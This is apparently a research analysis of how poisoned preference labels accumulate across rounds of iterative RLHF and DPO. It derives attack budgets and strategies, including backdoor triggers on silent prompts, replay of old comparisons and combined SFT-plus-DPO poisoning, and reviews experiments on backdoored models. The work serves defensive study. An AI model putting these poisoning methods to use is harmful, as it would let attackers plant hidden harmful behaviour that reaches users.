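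The practice is not universal, and descriptions of it sometimes conflict. Xu and colleagues list a 2024 method by Dong and others among those that continually update the reference, but Xiong and colleagues, whose lead author helped develop that method, say its reference was fixed. Some designs are mixed. The update in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), for example, penalizes distance from both the original model and the latest policy.

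### The sum of the rewards

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $r_t$ the reward that the developer fits in round $t$. With a moving reference, the optimal policy after one round is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r_1(y)/\beta)$. The second round multiplies this by $\exp(r_2(y)/\beta)$, and so on. Rescaling affects every response equally, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y)\right).$$

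With a fixed reference, only the last reward remains:

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r_T(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Huang, Jiang and colleagues state the moving-reference formula for a reward that stays the same, and He and colleagues prove a more general version of the formula.

The formula also lets us compare clean and poisoned runs whose references differ after the first round. Both runs began from $\pi_0$, so tracing them back to it makes the reference cancel again. What remains is the difference between two sums of rewards. If poisoning moves each round's rewards by at most $\Delta$, it moves their sum by at most $T\Delta$, and the one-round cap of $\exp(2\Delta/\beta)$ on the change in any response's probability becomes

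$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2T\Delta}{\beta}\right).$$

The cap on the KL divergence between the two policies rises from $\Delta^2/(2\beta^2)$ after one round to $T^2\Delta^2/(2\beta^2)$ after $T$ rounds. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, one round can cause a divergence of at most 0.02 nats and make a response at most 1.5 times as likely. After ten rounds, the limits are 2 nats and a factor of 55. The divergence also cannot exceed the largest log-probability ratio, $2T\Delta/\beta$, so in this example the cap grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$ from the 20th round onward.

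These caps follow from the exact solution, but in a real system it is hard to know which $\Delta$ to use after the first round. By then, labelers in the two runs see samples from different policies, so every record may differ, and Zhang and colleagues' bound for a single changed record no longer applies.

Training errors also accumulate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the policy still converges if every round ends close enough to its exact optimum, but their condition is very strict. If the original model gives an optimal response one time in ten, the condition requires each round in a run of ten to end within about 0.000005 nats of its optimum. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and how fast divergence grows in real training has to be measured.

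### A response that starts at one in a million

Suppose the original model's odds of giving a harmful answer rather than a safe one are one to a million. Honest labels alone would make the safe answer's reward 0.6 higher than the harmful answer's. In every round, an attacker's false labels shift this difference by 1.0 toward the harmful answer, so the fitted reward is 0.4 higher for the harmful answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, one round then adds 4 nats to the log-odds of the harmful answer, which start at $-13.8$.

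| Rounds completed | Harmful answers, fixed reference | Harmful answers, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.005% | 90% |

A fixed reference holds the odds of the harmful answer against the safe one near 5 in 100,000 for as long as the attack continues at this strength. With a moving reference, the harmful answer becomes more likely than the safe one after four rounds, although no single round multiplies its odds by more than 55. Making the harmful answer rarer at the start delays the attack only a little. At initial odds of one in a billion, the attacker would need six rounds instead of four.

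The attack is also less conspicuous than a single-round attack. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.4 means that the harmful answer wins 60% of its comparisons with the safe one, which could easily pass for honest disagreement. To reach even odds in one round, the harmful answer would need to win 80%.

All of these results are calculated from the exact solution. The papers on iterative training discussed here did not use poisoned feedback, so they don't measure how many rounds such an attack would take on a real model.

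### Clean rewards accumulate too

A moving reference accumulates honest feedback in the same way. Let $g_t$ be the reward gap that clean feedback would give the safe answer in round $t$, and $c_t$ the amount by which corruption shifts that gap toward the harmful one. After $T$ rounds the log-odds of the harmful answer are

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(\text{harmful})}{\pi_T(\text{safe})} = \log\frac{\pi_0(\text{harmful})}{\pi_0(\text{safe})} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t - g_t).$$

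The attacker gains over time only if the average corruption exceeds the average clean gap. Against a weaker attack, the moving reference is safer than the fixed one. If the corruption were 0.2 instead of 1.0, the reward would favor the safe answer by 0.4, and each round would lower the harmful answer's log-odds by 4 nats. After four rounds, the harmful answer's odds would be about 1 in 9 trillion, compared with about 1 in 55 million with a fixed reference.

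For a single pair of answers, the sign of the reward gap depends on which answer wins more comparisons, so the attacker must make the harmful answer win more than half of them, averaged in log-odds over the rounds. A moving reference lowers the required win rate from 80% toward 50% as the number of rounds grows, but never below 50%. A labeling contractor who supplies 1% of the labels, spread evenly, cannot raise the harmful answer's win rate above 50% on any question where honest labelers clearly agree.

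Spreading the attack over several rounds can also take more false labels in total. Suppose each round contains 100 comparisons of the two answers and honest labelers would favor the safe one in 90. The attacker must flip 70 labels to reach even odds in one round. Doing it over four rounds takes 49 flips per round, or 196 in all, because each round brings new honest labels to overcome. In Nika and colleagues' setting, which had no clean data, two steps instead took half as many comparisons as one. A moving reference reduces the total number of false labels the attacker needs when there is little honest feedback to overcome.

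Comparing the two designs at the same $\beta$ is also somewhat unfair to the moving reference, because four moving rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ give honest feedback as much influence as one round with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.025$. With that smaller coefficient, the attack in the example adds 16 nats and succeeds in a single round. A fixed reference protects the developer by limiting how much any feedback, honest or poisoned, can change the policy. Lowering $\beta$ to recover the improvement lost from honest feedback also removes most of that protection.

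The theory of iterative training supports the developer's side of the argument, provided that the labels are honest. He and colleagues prove that if the best response to each prompt has a true reward at least some fixed amount above the rest, the optimization error in iterative DPO shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A separate error from limited data remains. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that, with exact training and the right reward, the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

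$$\frac{\beta\log C}{T},$$

where $C$ is the average number of samples that the original model needs to produce an optimal response. Neither proof depends on the best response being good for anyone. If corruption puts a harmful answer at the top of the reward in every round, the same mathematics implies convergence to that answer, and its initial rarity enters only through a logarithm.

Drift caused by poisoning can keep growing even as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With corruption of 0.2 per round, the log-odds of the harmful answer after four rounds are 8 nats higher than they would be with clean feedback. But the answer is so rare under both the poisoned and clean policies that the KL divergence between them is close to zero. The cap of $\exp(2T\Delta/\beta)$ limits how much poisoning can change an answer's probability relative to the clean run. This relative change is a poor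 guide to harm when honest feedback is driving the probability toward zero.

### Silent prompts and a single corrupted round

Clean feedback gives no signal on some prompts because no honest comparison covers them or anything similar. The clean gap is then zero, and corruption of any size accumulates. A backdoor trigger is the clearest case, since honest labelers never see it. With $\beta = 0.1$, shifting the gap by 0.1 per round adds one nat to the log-odds each time, which raises odds of one in a million to just above even in 14 rounds.

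On such prompts, a limit on the reward can prevent an attack in one round but may not prevent it over two if the reference moves. Rewards that span one unit keep the harmful answer to about 2% of responses after one round. With a moving reference, a second round can add another 10 nats to the answer's log-odds and raise its share to 99.8%.

The attacker may also corrupt only one round. The next table continues the earlier example and gives the odds of the harmful answer after four rounds, assuming the developer fits each round's reward only to that round's comparisons.

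| Feedback on the two answers | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted in every round | 5 in 100,000 | 9 to 1 in favor |
| Corrupted in round 1, clean afterward | 2 in a billion | 0.8 in a trillion |
| Corrupted in round 1, silent afterward | 1 in a million | 5 in 100,000 |

If honest feedback continues, one clean round more than undoes the damage, removing 6 nats after the attack added 4. If feedback stops, a policy with a moving reference stays where the attack left it. With a fixed reference, the policy returns to the original model as soon as the training data no longer includes the corrupted comparisons.

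*TPMM-DPO* argues that bias from noisy preferences passes into the next round through the reference and that later rounds may amplify it. The formula supports the claim that the bias persists, but amplification requires something more, such as new errors in the same direction.

Reusing old data can have the same effect as new errors. Like Stiennon and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues add each round's comparisons to a growing dataset, at least in their written algorithm. Suppose a developer does this with a moving reference, and a prompt receives false comparisons only in the first round. In the second round, the fitted reward still favors the harmful answer by 0.4, but the reference now includes the first shift. The same corrupted batch therefore adds 4 nats every round, and after four rounds the odds of the harmful answer are 9 to 1, the same as if the attacker had continued. With a fixed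 reference, the old comparisons keep the odds at 5 in 100,000 but cannot raise them further.

Later honest comparisons on the same prompt would dilute the old ones. If four rounds contribute equally and the last three are honest, the corrupted batch makes up only a quarter of the pooled data. This replay effect is derived from the exact solution, and it suggests that developers who move the reference should be careful about retraining on old comparisons.

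### Momentum

He and colleagues' method, Accelerated Preference Optimization, changes the weights in the sum. They show that iterative preference training has the form of a proximal point method, a general scheme of repeated small optimization problems, and add a standard technique for speeding such schemes up. After each round, the method pushes the policy further in the direction it has just moved. If $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy that training produces in round $t$, the reference for the next round is

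$$\pi_t(y) \propto \hat\pi_t(y)\left(\frac{\hat\pi_t(y)}{\hat\pi_{t-1}(y)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. After $T$ rounds, the trained policy is

$$\hat\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-\alpha^{T+1-t}}{1-\alpha}\,r_t(y)\right).$$

The latest reward has a weight of 1, the one before it $1+\alpha$, and the one before that $1+\alpha+\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value from He and colleagues' main experiment, the weights approach 1.43 for older rounds. In the one-in-a-million example, three rounds add 14.8 nats instead of 12, so the harmful answer's probability reaches 72% and the attacker needs one fewer round.

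With momentum, the effect of a single corrupted round also keeps growing after the attack ends. If no further feedback arrives, the initial shift of 4 nats grows to 5.2 after the next round and approaches 5.7, which raises the odds from 5 in 100,000 to about 3 in 10,000. Clean rewards receive the same extra weight, so when corruption and honest feedback are constant, momentum speeds up the outcome without changing which of them prevails.

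An accidental bias in He and colleagues' experiment resembles persistent corruption. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds on comparisons labeled by a separate reward model, which tended to favor longer responses. Under ordinary iterative DPO, the average response grew from 1,676 characters to 2,369, then 2,529, then 2,736. With momentum, it reached 2,950. He and colleagues say the effect accumulates as the Mistral model trains on its own output.

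The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo also rose, from 17.1% to 30.0% under iterative DPO and to 31.7% with momentum. A labeling bias and a real improvement therefore grew together, as we would expect from the sum of rewards. But about two-thirds of the growth in length under iterative DPO came in the first round, and without a fixed-reference run for comparison, we can't tell how much of the rest came from moving the reference.

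### Which responses labelers see

Labelers can judge only the responses they are shown, so when those responses come from the current policy, each increase in a harmful answer's probability gives the attacker more comparisons to mislabel in the next round. Suppose labelers see 20,000 pairs per round, drawn at random from the current policy, and the harmful answer is possible for every prompt. The table follows the moving-reference example.

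| Round | Share of harmful answers before the round | Expected number among 40,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 119 |
| 4 | 14% | 5,600 |

The harmful answer has only a 4% chance of appearing in the first round. To get started, the attacker would probably need to write responses, exploit a reward model that generalizes from false labels on other answers, or poison the model before preference training. The earlier calculation assumed that the attacker had already solved this problem.

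*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about coverage for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It shows that training on a fixed set of sampled responses cannot recover a response missing from the set, however long the training continues. The number of samples needed to find a response is roughly inversely proportional to its probability. A 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once takes about 3 million samples from the original model, 55,000 after one round and 1,000 after two. Shu and colleagues recommend refreshing the sampler with the current policy when good answers are too rare to find, but this would also bring an attacker's answer into the samples.

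More frequent harmful answers also give honest labelers more to reject. An attacker with a fixed share of the labelers keeps the same share of the votes at any frequency, but one with a fixed number of false labels can mislabel a smaller share of the harmful answer's appearances as it becomes more common. For example, an attacker who can choose which comparisons to mislabel but has only 100 false labels per round can cover most appearances of the harmful answer in round 3 but only about 2% in round 4. With a clean gap of 0.6, the honest labels then cut the odds of the harmful answer by a factor of about 400 in one round. Such an attacker can sustain the answer at a low frequency but would struggle to make it dominant.

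An attacker who gets past that point benefits because the policy's answers become less varied. After a fifth corrupted round, the policy in the example gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time, so only about 80 of 20,000 random pairs contain one harmful and one safe answer. In nearly all the others, honest labelers must choose between two harmful answers, so they have little opportunity to reverse the change.

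Xiong and colleagues observed both parts of this process with correct labels. The share of sampled solutions that were correct rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, while the variety of solutions fell quickly. To preserve variety, they drew 20 of every 30 samples from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. This raised accuracy on MATH to 51.2%, compared with 49.5% when all samples came from the current model. In the poisoned example, the same mixture would raise the safe answer's share of samples after the fifth round from 0.2% to 3.5%, giving honest labelers far more chances to choose it. Xiong and colleagues used the mixture to improve math performance, so its value against poisoning is inferred and still needs to be tested.

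## Four rounds of RLHF with an imperfect reward model

The formulas for fixed and moving references assume that every round ends at its exact optimum. Real policies stop short of it, and real reward models have errors even when every label is honest. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small models for four rounds to see whether such errors shrink or build up. They did not poison any feedback, but some policies learned to exploit the reward model's errors early on, and later rounds with correct labels did not always repair the damage.

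### The experiment

Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the true quality of the responses stops improving or falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality, so Wolf and colleagues replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million, too few to reproduce the gold model's judgments exactly.

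The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions. Each round had three steps.

1. The current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one.
2. The researchers trained a small reward model on these labels, always starting from the same base model.
3. They ran PPO against the small reward model for 6,000 steps, with a KL coefficient β of 0.0001.

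Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen prompts with both the small and the gold reward models. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds. One configuration, which restarted from the SFT model and used only the latest comparisons, had only four seeds because computing time ran out.

The best results came from restarting each round at the SFT model and training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores narrowed each round, with little further gain after the third. Slight overoptimization remained after the fourth.

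In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores even beyond that distance. The same divergence from the reference policy therefore did much less harm when the reward model was more accurate.

Comparing average scores missed some of the remaining error. The highest-scoring responses have the most influence on training, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of small-model and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far from the responses in the reward model's training data, and it grew fastest in the first round.

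### Three ways to start a round

A developer can start each new round from the SFT model, from the last policy, or from a blend of earlier models. For the blend, Wolf and colleagues averaged model weights. If $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ are the weights at the start of the previous round and $\theta_{k-1}$ those at its end, the next round starts from

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}.$$

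The second round therefore starts partway between the SFT model and the first round's policy. Setting $\eta = 0$ restarts every round from the SFT model, and $\eta = 1$ starts each round from the previous round's policy. The starting model is also the reference for the KL penalty, so the reference stays fixed when $\eta = 0$ and changes each round when $\eta = 1$.

| Start of each round | Reference policy | Result over four rounds |
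|---|---|---|
| SFT model | SFT model | Least overoptimization and the best gold scores |
| Interpolation | Interpolated model | Steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimized seeds did not recover |
| Last policy | Last policy | Overoptimized again in round 2, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

With the second and third methods, later rounds began far from the SFT model because each round's divergence added to that of earlier rounds. This matches the direction that the accumulated-reward formula predicts, but the experiment did not test the predicted rate.

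The last-policy runs failed, while the runs that restarted from the SFT model improved every round. Both trained each reward model on an equal sample of comparisons from every round so far, so differences in how the researchers reused old comparisons do not explain the failure. The comparisons themselves did differ, because each run's current policy wrote the responses.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training. PPO learns only from responses that the policy generates, so it then has few alternatives to reinforce. The exact solution leaves out this difficulty, and the earlier example in which one clean round undid a corrupted one assumed that training could raise the probability of a safe answer however rare it had become. The last-policy runs did not recover despite two more rounds of correct labels after the second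 round.

Interpolation worked better with the 160-million-parameter reward model. Wolf and colleagues did not run more rounds, but they suggest that with more, interpolation might match or overtake restarting from the SFT model, which limits progress by discarding the previous round's policy training.

### How weak the penalty was

At $\beta = 0.0001$, a policy that moves 200 nats from its reference loses 0.02 units of reward to the KL penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.02 means that the higher-reward response wins 50.5% of comparisons, so a barely detectable gain in score could offset the penalty for a very large move. For rewards that span one unit, the cap on log-probability ratios is 10,000 nats, far beyond the distances at which the first-round policies collapsed.

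An earlier experiment gives an idea of how strong the penalty would have to be. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) ran one round of PPO with AlpacaFarm prompts and the same gold model, but a larger policy of 1.4 billion parameters. They reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which is 2,000 times the value that Wolf and colleagues used, and a penalty that strong reduced performance significantly. When they trained five reward models and used the lowest score, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough.

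In Wolf and colleagues' runs, the number of training steps and the learning rate probably limited drift more than the KL penalty did. The penalty was so weak that changing its reference policy would hardly change the training objective. The last-policy runs therefore probably failed because they started from damaged weights, and would have failed in much the same way with the SFT model as their reference.

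Separating the two effects would require starting some runs from the last policy while keeping the SFT model as the reference, with a β large enough to restrain the policy. Wolf and colleagues report no such runs. Their results are good evidence that damage can persist through a policy's weights, though only weak evidence about whether a moving reference makes it worse.

### Pooling comparisons from all rounds

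Wolf and colleagues tested three ways to choose the reward model's training data, restarting from the SFT model in each case. They used only the latest round's comparisons, a sample of constant size from all rounds, or all the comparisons so far. Using all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, most clearly when the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model was between 50 and 200 nats.

The advantage may come mostly from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues give this explanation and cite earlier work in which larger datasets reduced overoptimization. Ensuring that each prompt appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference.

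They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores did not significantly improve on using the newest model alone. With the larger models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooling the data.

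Keeping old comparisons carried no risk in this experiment because all the labels matched the gold model's judgments. Suppose instead that an attacker flips 100 of the 1,000 labels in the first round and then stops. With pooling, the false labels still make up 2.5% of the data in the fourth round, and a sample drawn equally from all rounds contains the same share on average.

Combining reward models would also preserve some of the attack. If the developer averages the scores in the fourth round, the poisoned model from the first round still has a quarter of the weight. Taking the lowest score protects against a poisoned model that rates a harmful answer too highly, since a clean model's lower score can replace it. But it doesn't protect against one that rates a good answer too low, so an attacker who wants to suppress the medicine warning would need to corrupt only one of the four models.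 These consequences follow from how the methods combine data and scores, and Wolf and colleagues did not test them.

### Honest errors and correct new labels

When a policy in this experiment produced a bad response that the small reward model overrated, that response could appear in the next round's comparisons. The gold model would label it as worse, and the new reward model could learn from the correction. An attacker who still controlled the labels would mark the same response as better. The improvement in the runs that restarted from the SFT model therefore shows what honest feedback can repair, but it is little evidence of what would happen under a continuing attack.

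An attacker can also choose errors that produce a particular behavior, whereas the reward models' errors in this experiment came from limited model size and data. The gold scores measured overall quality, so they would probably not have revealed a backdoor that affected only a few prompts.

Correct labels may also fail to remove an unwanted behavior that tends to appear in good answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on prompts containing the phrase "can you", its better responses tended to mention AI and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses had similar content, it ranked the one that didn't mention AI higher 79.4% of the time. Even so, one round of PPO or DPO raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

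The rankings were reasonable, but a comparison records only which response is better, not why. Hahm and colleagues also tried iterated RLHF, citing Wolf and colleagues, and report that it did not solve the problem without lowering response quality. The link between quality and keyword came from the model's original training data, not from false preference labels. An attacker who could influence an earlier training stage might create a similar link, which honest labelers would then reinforce.

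Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy determines the data for the next reward model, which then determines the next policy. Errors can carry over from one round to the next even if the reference policy never changes.

Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem under which such a loop converges to a single stable reward model. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses it is next trained on. They say PPO generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can produce a very different policy. A stronger KL penalty should help, because a reward change of $\Delta$ can shift log-odds by at most $2\Delta/\beta$. For a reward change of 0.001, raising $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowers this limit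 from 20 nats to 0.02.

### Random label flips over three rounds

*TPMM-DPO* adds false labels in every round, which brings it closer to poisoning. It argues that errors pass from one round to the next through the reference, and proposes building the reference by averaging the weights of policies from several rounds, in proportions learned from the preference data.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$. After each round, the policy generated new responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them, and the researchers flipped each label at random with a set probability. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's. The first-round results are the same for both methods because both start with the SFT model as the reference.

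| Labels flipped | Round 1, both methods | Round 2, last policy as reference | Round 3, last policy as reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The results with 50% and 70% false labels are roughly what the sum of rewards would predict. At 50%, the labels carry no information, and the policy stays about as good as the SFT model. At 70%, the policy gets worse every round because most of the labels are false.

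The decline in the third round at 10% and 30% is harder to explain. Correct labels still outnumber false ones at those rates, so at the exact optimum the policy should keep improving, but more slowly. The model may be fitting individual false labels. If each prompt has only one comparison in a round, there is no correct label on the same pair to offset a false one. The clean run improved in all three rounds, so the false labels probably contributed to the decline, although the exact solution does not explain how.

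*TPMM-DPO* includes clean runs, so we can compare each noisy policy with the one trained on clean feedback. This comparison defines poisoning-induced drift, although here it measures only answer quality. The next table gives the win rate lost to false labels, in percentage points relative to the clean run of the same method.

| Labels flipped | Loss after round 1, both methods | Loss after round 3, last policy as reference | Loss after round 3, merged reference |
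|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 14.9 | 20.7 |
| 70% | 9.0 | 21.1 | 24.4 |

The loss from false labels grew between the first and third rounds at every noise level, which fits the claim that errors accumulate. But the merged reference reduced this loss only at 10% noise. At the other three levels, the merged-reference runs lost more to false labels than the runs with the ordinary moving reference. They still scored higher overall because merging raised the third-round win rate by 6.9 points even without false labels. If merging worked mainly by keeping noise out of the reference, it should have made little difference in the clean runs.

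The results support the claim that noisy feedback does more damage over several rounds, but they don't show how much of the growing loss came from the moving reference and how much from new false labels in each round. The most useful missing comparison is a run that keeps the SFT model as the reference in all three rounds. A more direct test of inheritance would flip labels only in the first round, then compare fixed and moving references on clean feedback. The noise was also random, while an attacker would concentrate false labels on a chosen topic or behavior.

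### Longer answers and amplified traits

An earlier study found that a shared error in automatic labels can also grow over several rounds. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on their own responses, using a separate reward model, PairRM, to choose the better and worse ones. The model generating the responses and the reference policy both changed every round. Benchmark scores improved, but the responses became much longer, a problem the paper calls length exploitation.

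Answers also grew longer without iteration. In a single round with the same prompts and ranking model, replacing other models' responses with the model's own raised the average answer from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Another team trained the same base model iteratively on the same prompts with PairRM, and its answers averaged 2,736 characters. The two training procedures differed in other ways, and Shen and colleagues say their own iterative runs had more training steps than their single-round runs. They also found that stronger base models generally had fewer problems with length. They did not test the effect of a fixed versus a moving reference separately, so their observation does not show how much the moving reference contributed.

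They suspect that the DPO loss is partly responsible. A model's own responses to a prompt have an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for responses from other models. The reward model therefore has trouble ranking the model's own responses correctly, but DPO still pushes their probabilities apart. Small, consistent ranking errors, such as a preference for longer responses, could then have a large effect.

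Their remedy gives the reference policy more influence. It multiplies the reference's log-odds in the DPO loss by $1+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0.02 and 0.07 in their tests, and adds a term that keeps the preferred response likely. In their experiments, responses were shorter for the same level of performance. If we leave out the added term, the optimal policy after a round satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = (1+\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

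With a moving reference, each round therefore amplifies the previous policy's preferences. After ten rounds with $\alpha = 0.05$, the first round's reward would count about 1.55 times as much as the tenth round's. A method that reduces length exploitation could make the effects of an early poisoning attack last longer, although nobody has tested this.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) more directly compared restarting each round from the original model with continuing from the latest one. They used DPO to give a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism. In each later round, they marked the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. The trait grew or persisted in most settings, and sometimes became extreme, when each round continued from the latest model, but it mostly did not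 grow when each round restarted from the original. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second round.

These labels always favored the model that already had the trait, so they resemble persistent corruption more than honest error. The contrast matches the exact solution's predictions for fixed and moving references. However, Roe and colleagues used each round's starting model as its reference, as Wolf and colleagues did, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects either. Roe and colleagues used stronger penalties, including $\beta = 0.1$ in a run where the model's mystical, effusive tone grew until its answers became short and repetitive.

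## When the poisoned model becomes the reference

An attacker who poisons the SFT data can compromise the reference policy before preference training begins. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to a model that already misbehaves. Sanderson and colleagues tested this by poisoning the SFT data, the preference data or both, and training models through two or three stages. Each preference stage started from the previous stage's model and used it as the reference.

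### How the experiment worked

The experiments used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. In each poisoned example, a trigger phrase, which was an ordinary English sentence, was added to the harmful request, and a harmful answer replaced the refusal. SFT poisoning rates are shares of the 4,500 refusal examples, so 2% means 90 examples. Poisoning 2% was enough for an attack success rate above 90% before preference training, and the models gave almost no harmful answers without the trigger.

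For preference training, they took the comparisons Rando and Tramèr had used and poisoned a random share in the same way, by adding a trigger and flipping the label. The appendix lists a KL coefficient β of 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, and the paper reports no runs with other values.

To measure attack success, the researchers gave each final model 250 held-out harmful requests and checked the responses for compliance. Refusals and nonsense counted as failed attacks. A bare offer to help counted as much as detailed instructions, so they also scored the responses with a clean reward model, which tends to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers. They don't mention repeating any run with a different random seed.

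### Poisoning SFT and DPO together

The next table gives the results for Qwen 1.7B. The record counts are estimates based on the assumption that DPO used all 42,537 comparisons in the dataset, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did.

| SFT refusal examples poisoned | DPO comparisons poisoned | Poisoned records (estimate) | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | Up to 180 | 0% |
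| 0% | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 448 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 303 | 60.8% |

SFT poisoning alone looked harmless after clean DPO. But with 0.5% of the SFT refusals poisoned, the attacker needed to poison only 1% of the comparisons to reach 100% success, compared with 2% when the SFT data were clean. Testing each stage separately therefore underestimates what the attacks can do together, a problem Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion". The combined attack also reached a high success rate in fewer training steps than poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone.

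The paper describes the two attacks as additive and compares budgets by adding the percentages, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. It treats poisoning 0.5% of the SFT data plus 1% of the DPO data as equal to poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data, although the split takes about 190 fewer poisoned records. It also describes 2% SFT plus 0.5% DPO as a larger budget with a worse result, although this takes about 145 fewer records than the 0.5% plus 1% split, which reached 100% success. The 60.8% success rate of the 2% plus 0.5% split is therefore weak evidence that SFT poisoning wastes the attacker's effort. In these runs, 23 poisoned SFT examples helped the attacker more than 213 extra poisoned comparisons did. One possible reason is that an SFT example gives the model a whole harmful answer to imitate, while a flipped comparison only reverses a preference between two responses.

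The difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 prompts out of 250. That is too many for the choice of prompts to explain, but a second training run might have produced a different gap.

### Poisoning SFT and PPO together

PPO was harder to attack. Poisoning either the SFT data or 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect when the other was clean. Poisoning 2% of the SFT refusals together with 5% of the comparisons succeeded on the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues call the two attacks complementary.

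Qwen 1.7B resisted the combined attack. Even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned, the clean reward model scored Qwen's responses about the same with and without the trigger. However, a chart showing the combined attack succeeding is also captioned Qwen 1.7B, possibly in error. The results for Llama 8B are clearer, as its scores with and without the trigger differed clearly only when both datasets contained poison. Poisoning 0.5% of the SFT refusals was enough if 5% of the comparisons were also poisoned.

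The researchers also gave the two stages different triggers, as if two attackers were working independently. After poisoned DPO, Llama's responses had an average reward score of 1.14 with no trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers at once gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. After PPO, neither trigger had much effect. An early attack therefore seems to help a later one mainly when they share a trigger.

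### A clean stage in the middle

The longest pipeline consisted of SFT, then DPO, then PPO with the DPO model as the new reference. The researchers tested it on Llama 8B and Qwen 8B, with 5% of the reward model's comparisons poisoned in every run. When the SFT data were poisoned and the DPO data were clean, DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. When the DPO data were poisoned, the backdoor persisted through PPO, whether or not the SFT data were also poisoned.

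This complicates Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. They base that conclusion on the backdoor reappearing when the preference data are poisoned. But in the two-stage runs, the poisoned comparisons replaced clean ones from the start, so clean training had not suppressed the backdoor first. Only the three-stage pipeline tested whether later poisoning could revive a suppressed backdoor, and the poisoning failed to revive it, though stronger poisoning might have succeeded.

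### Starting log-odds as an explanation

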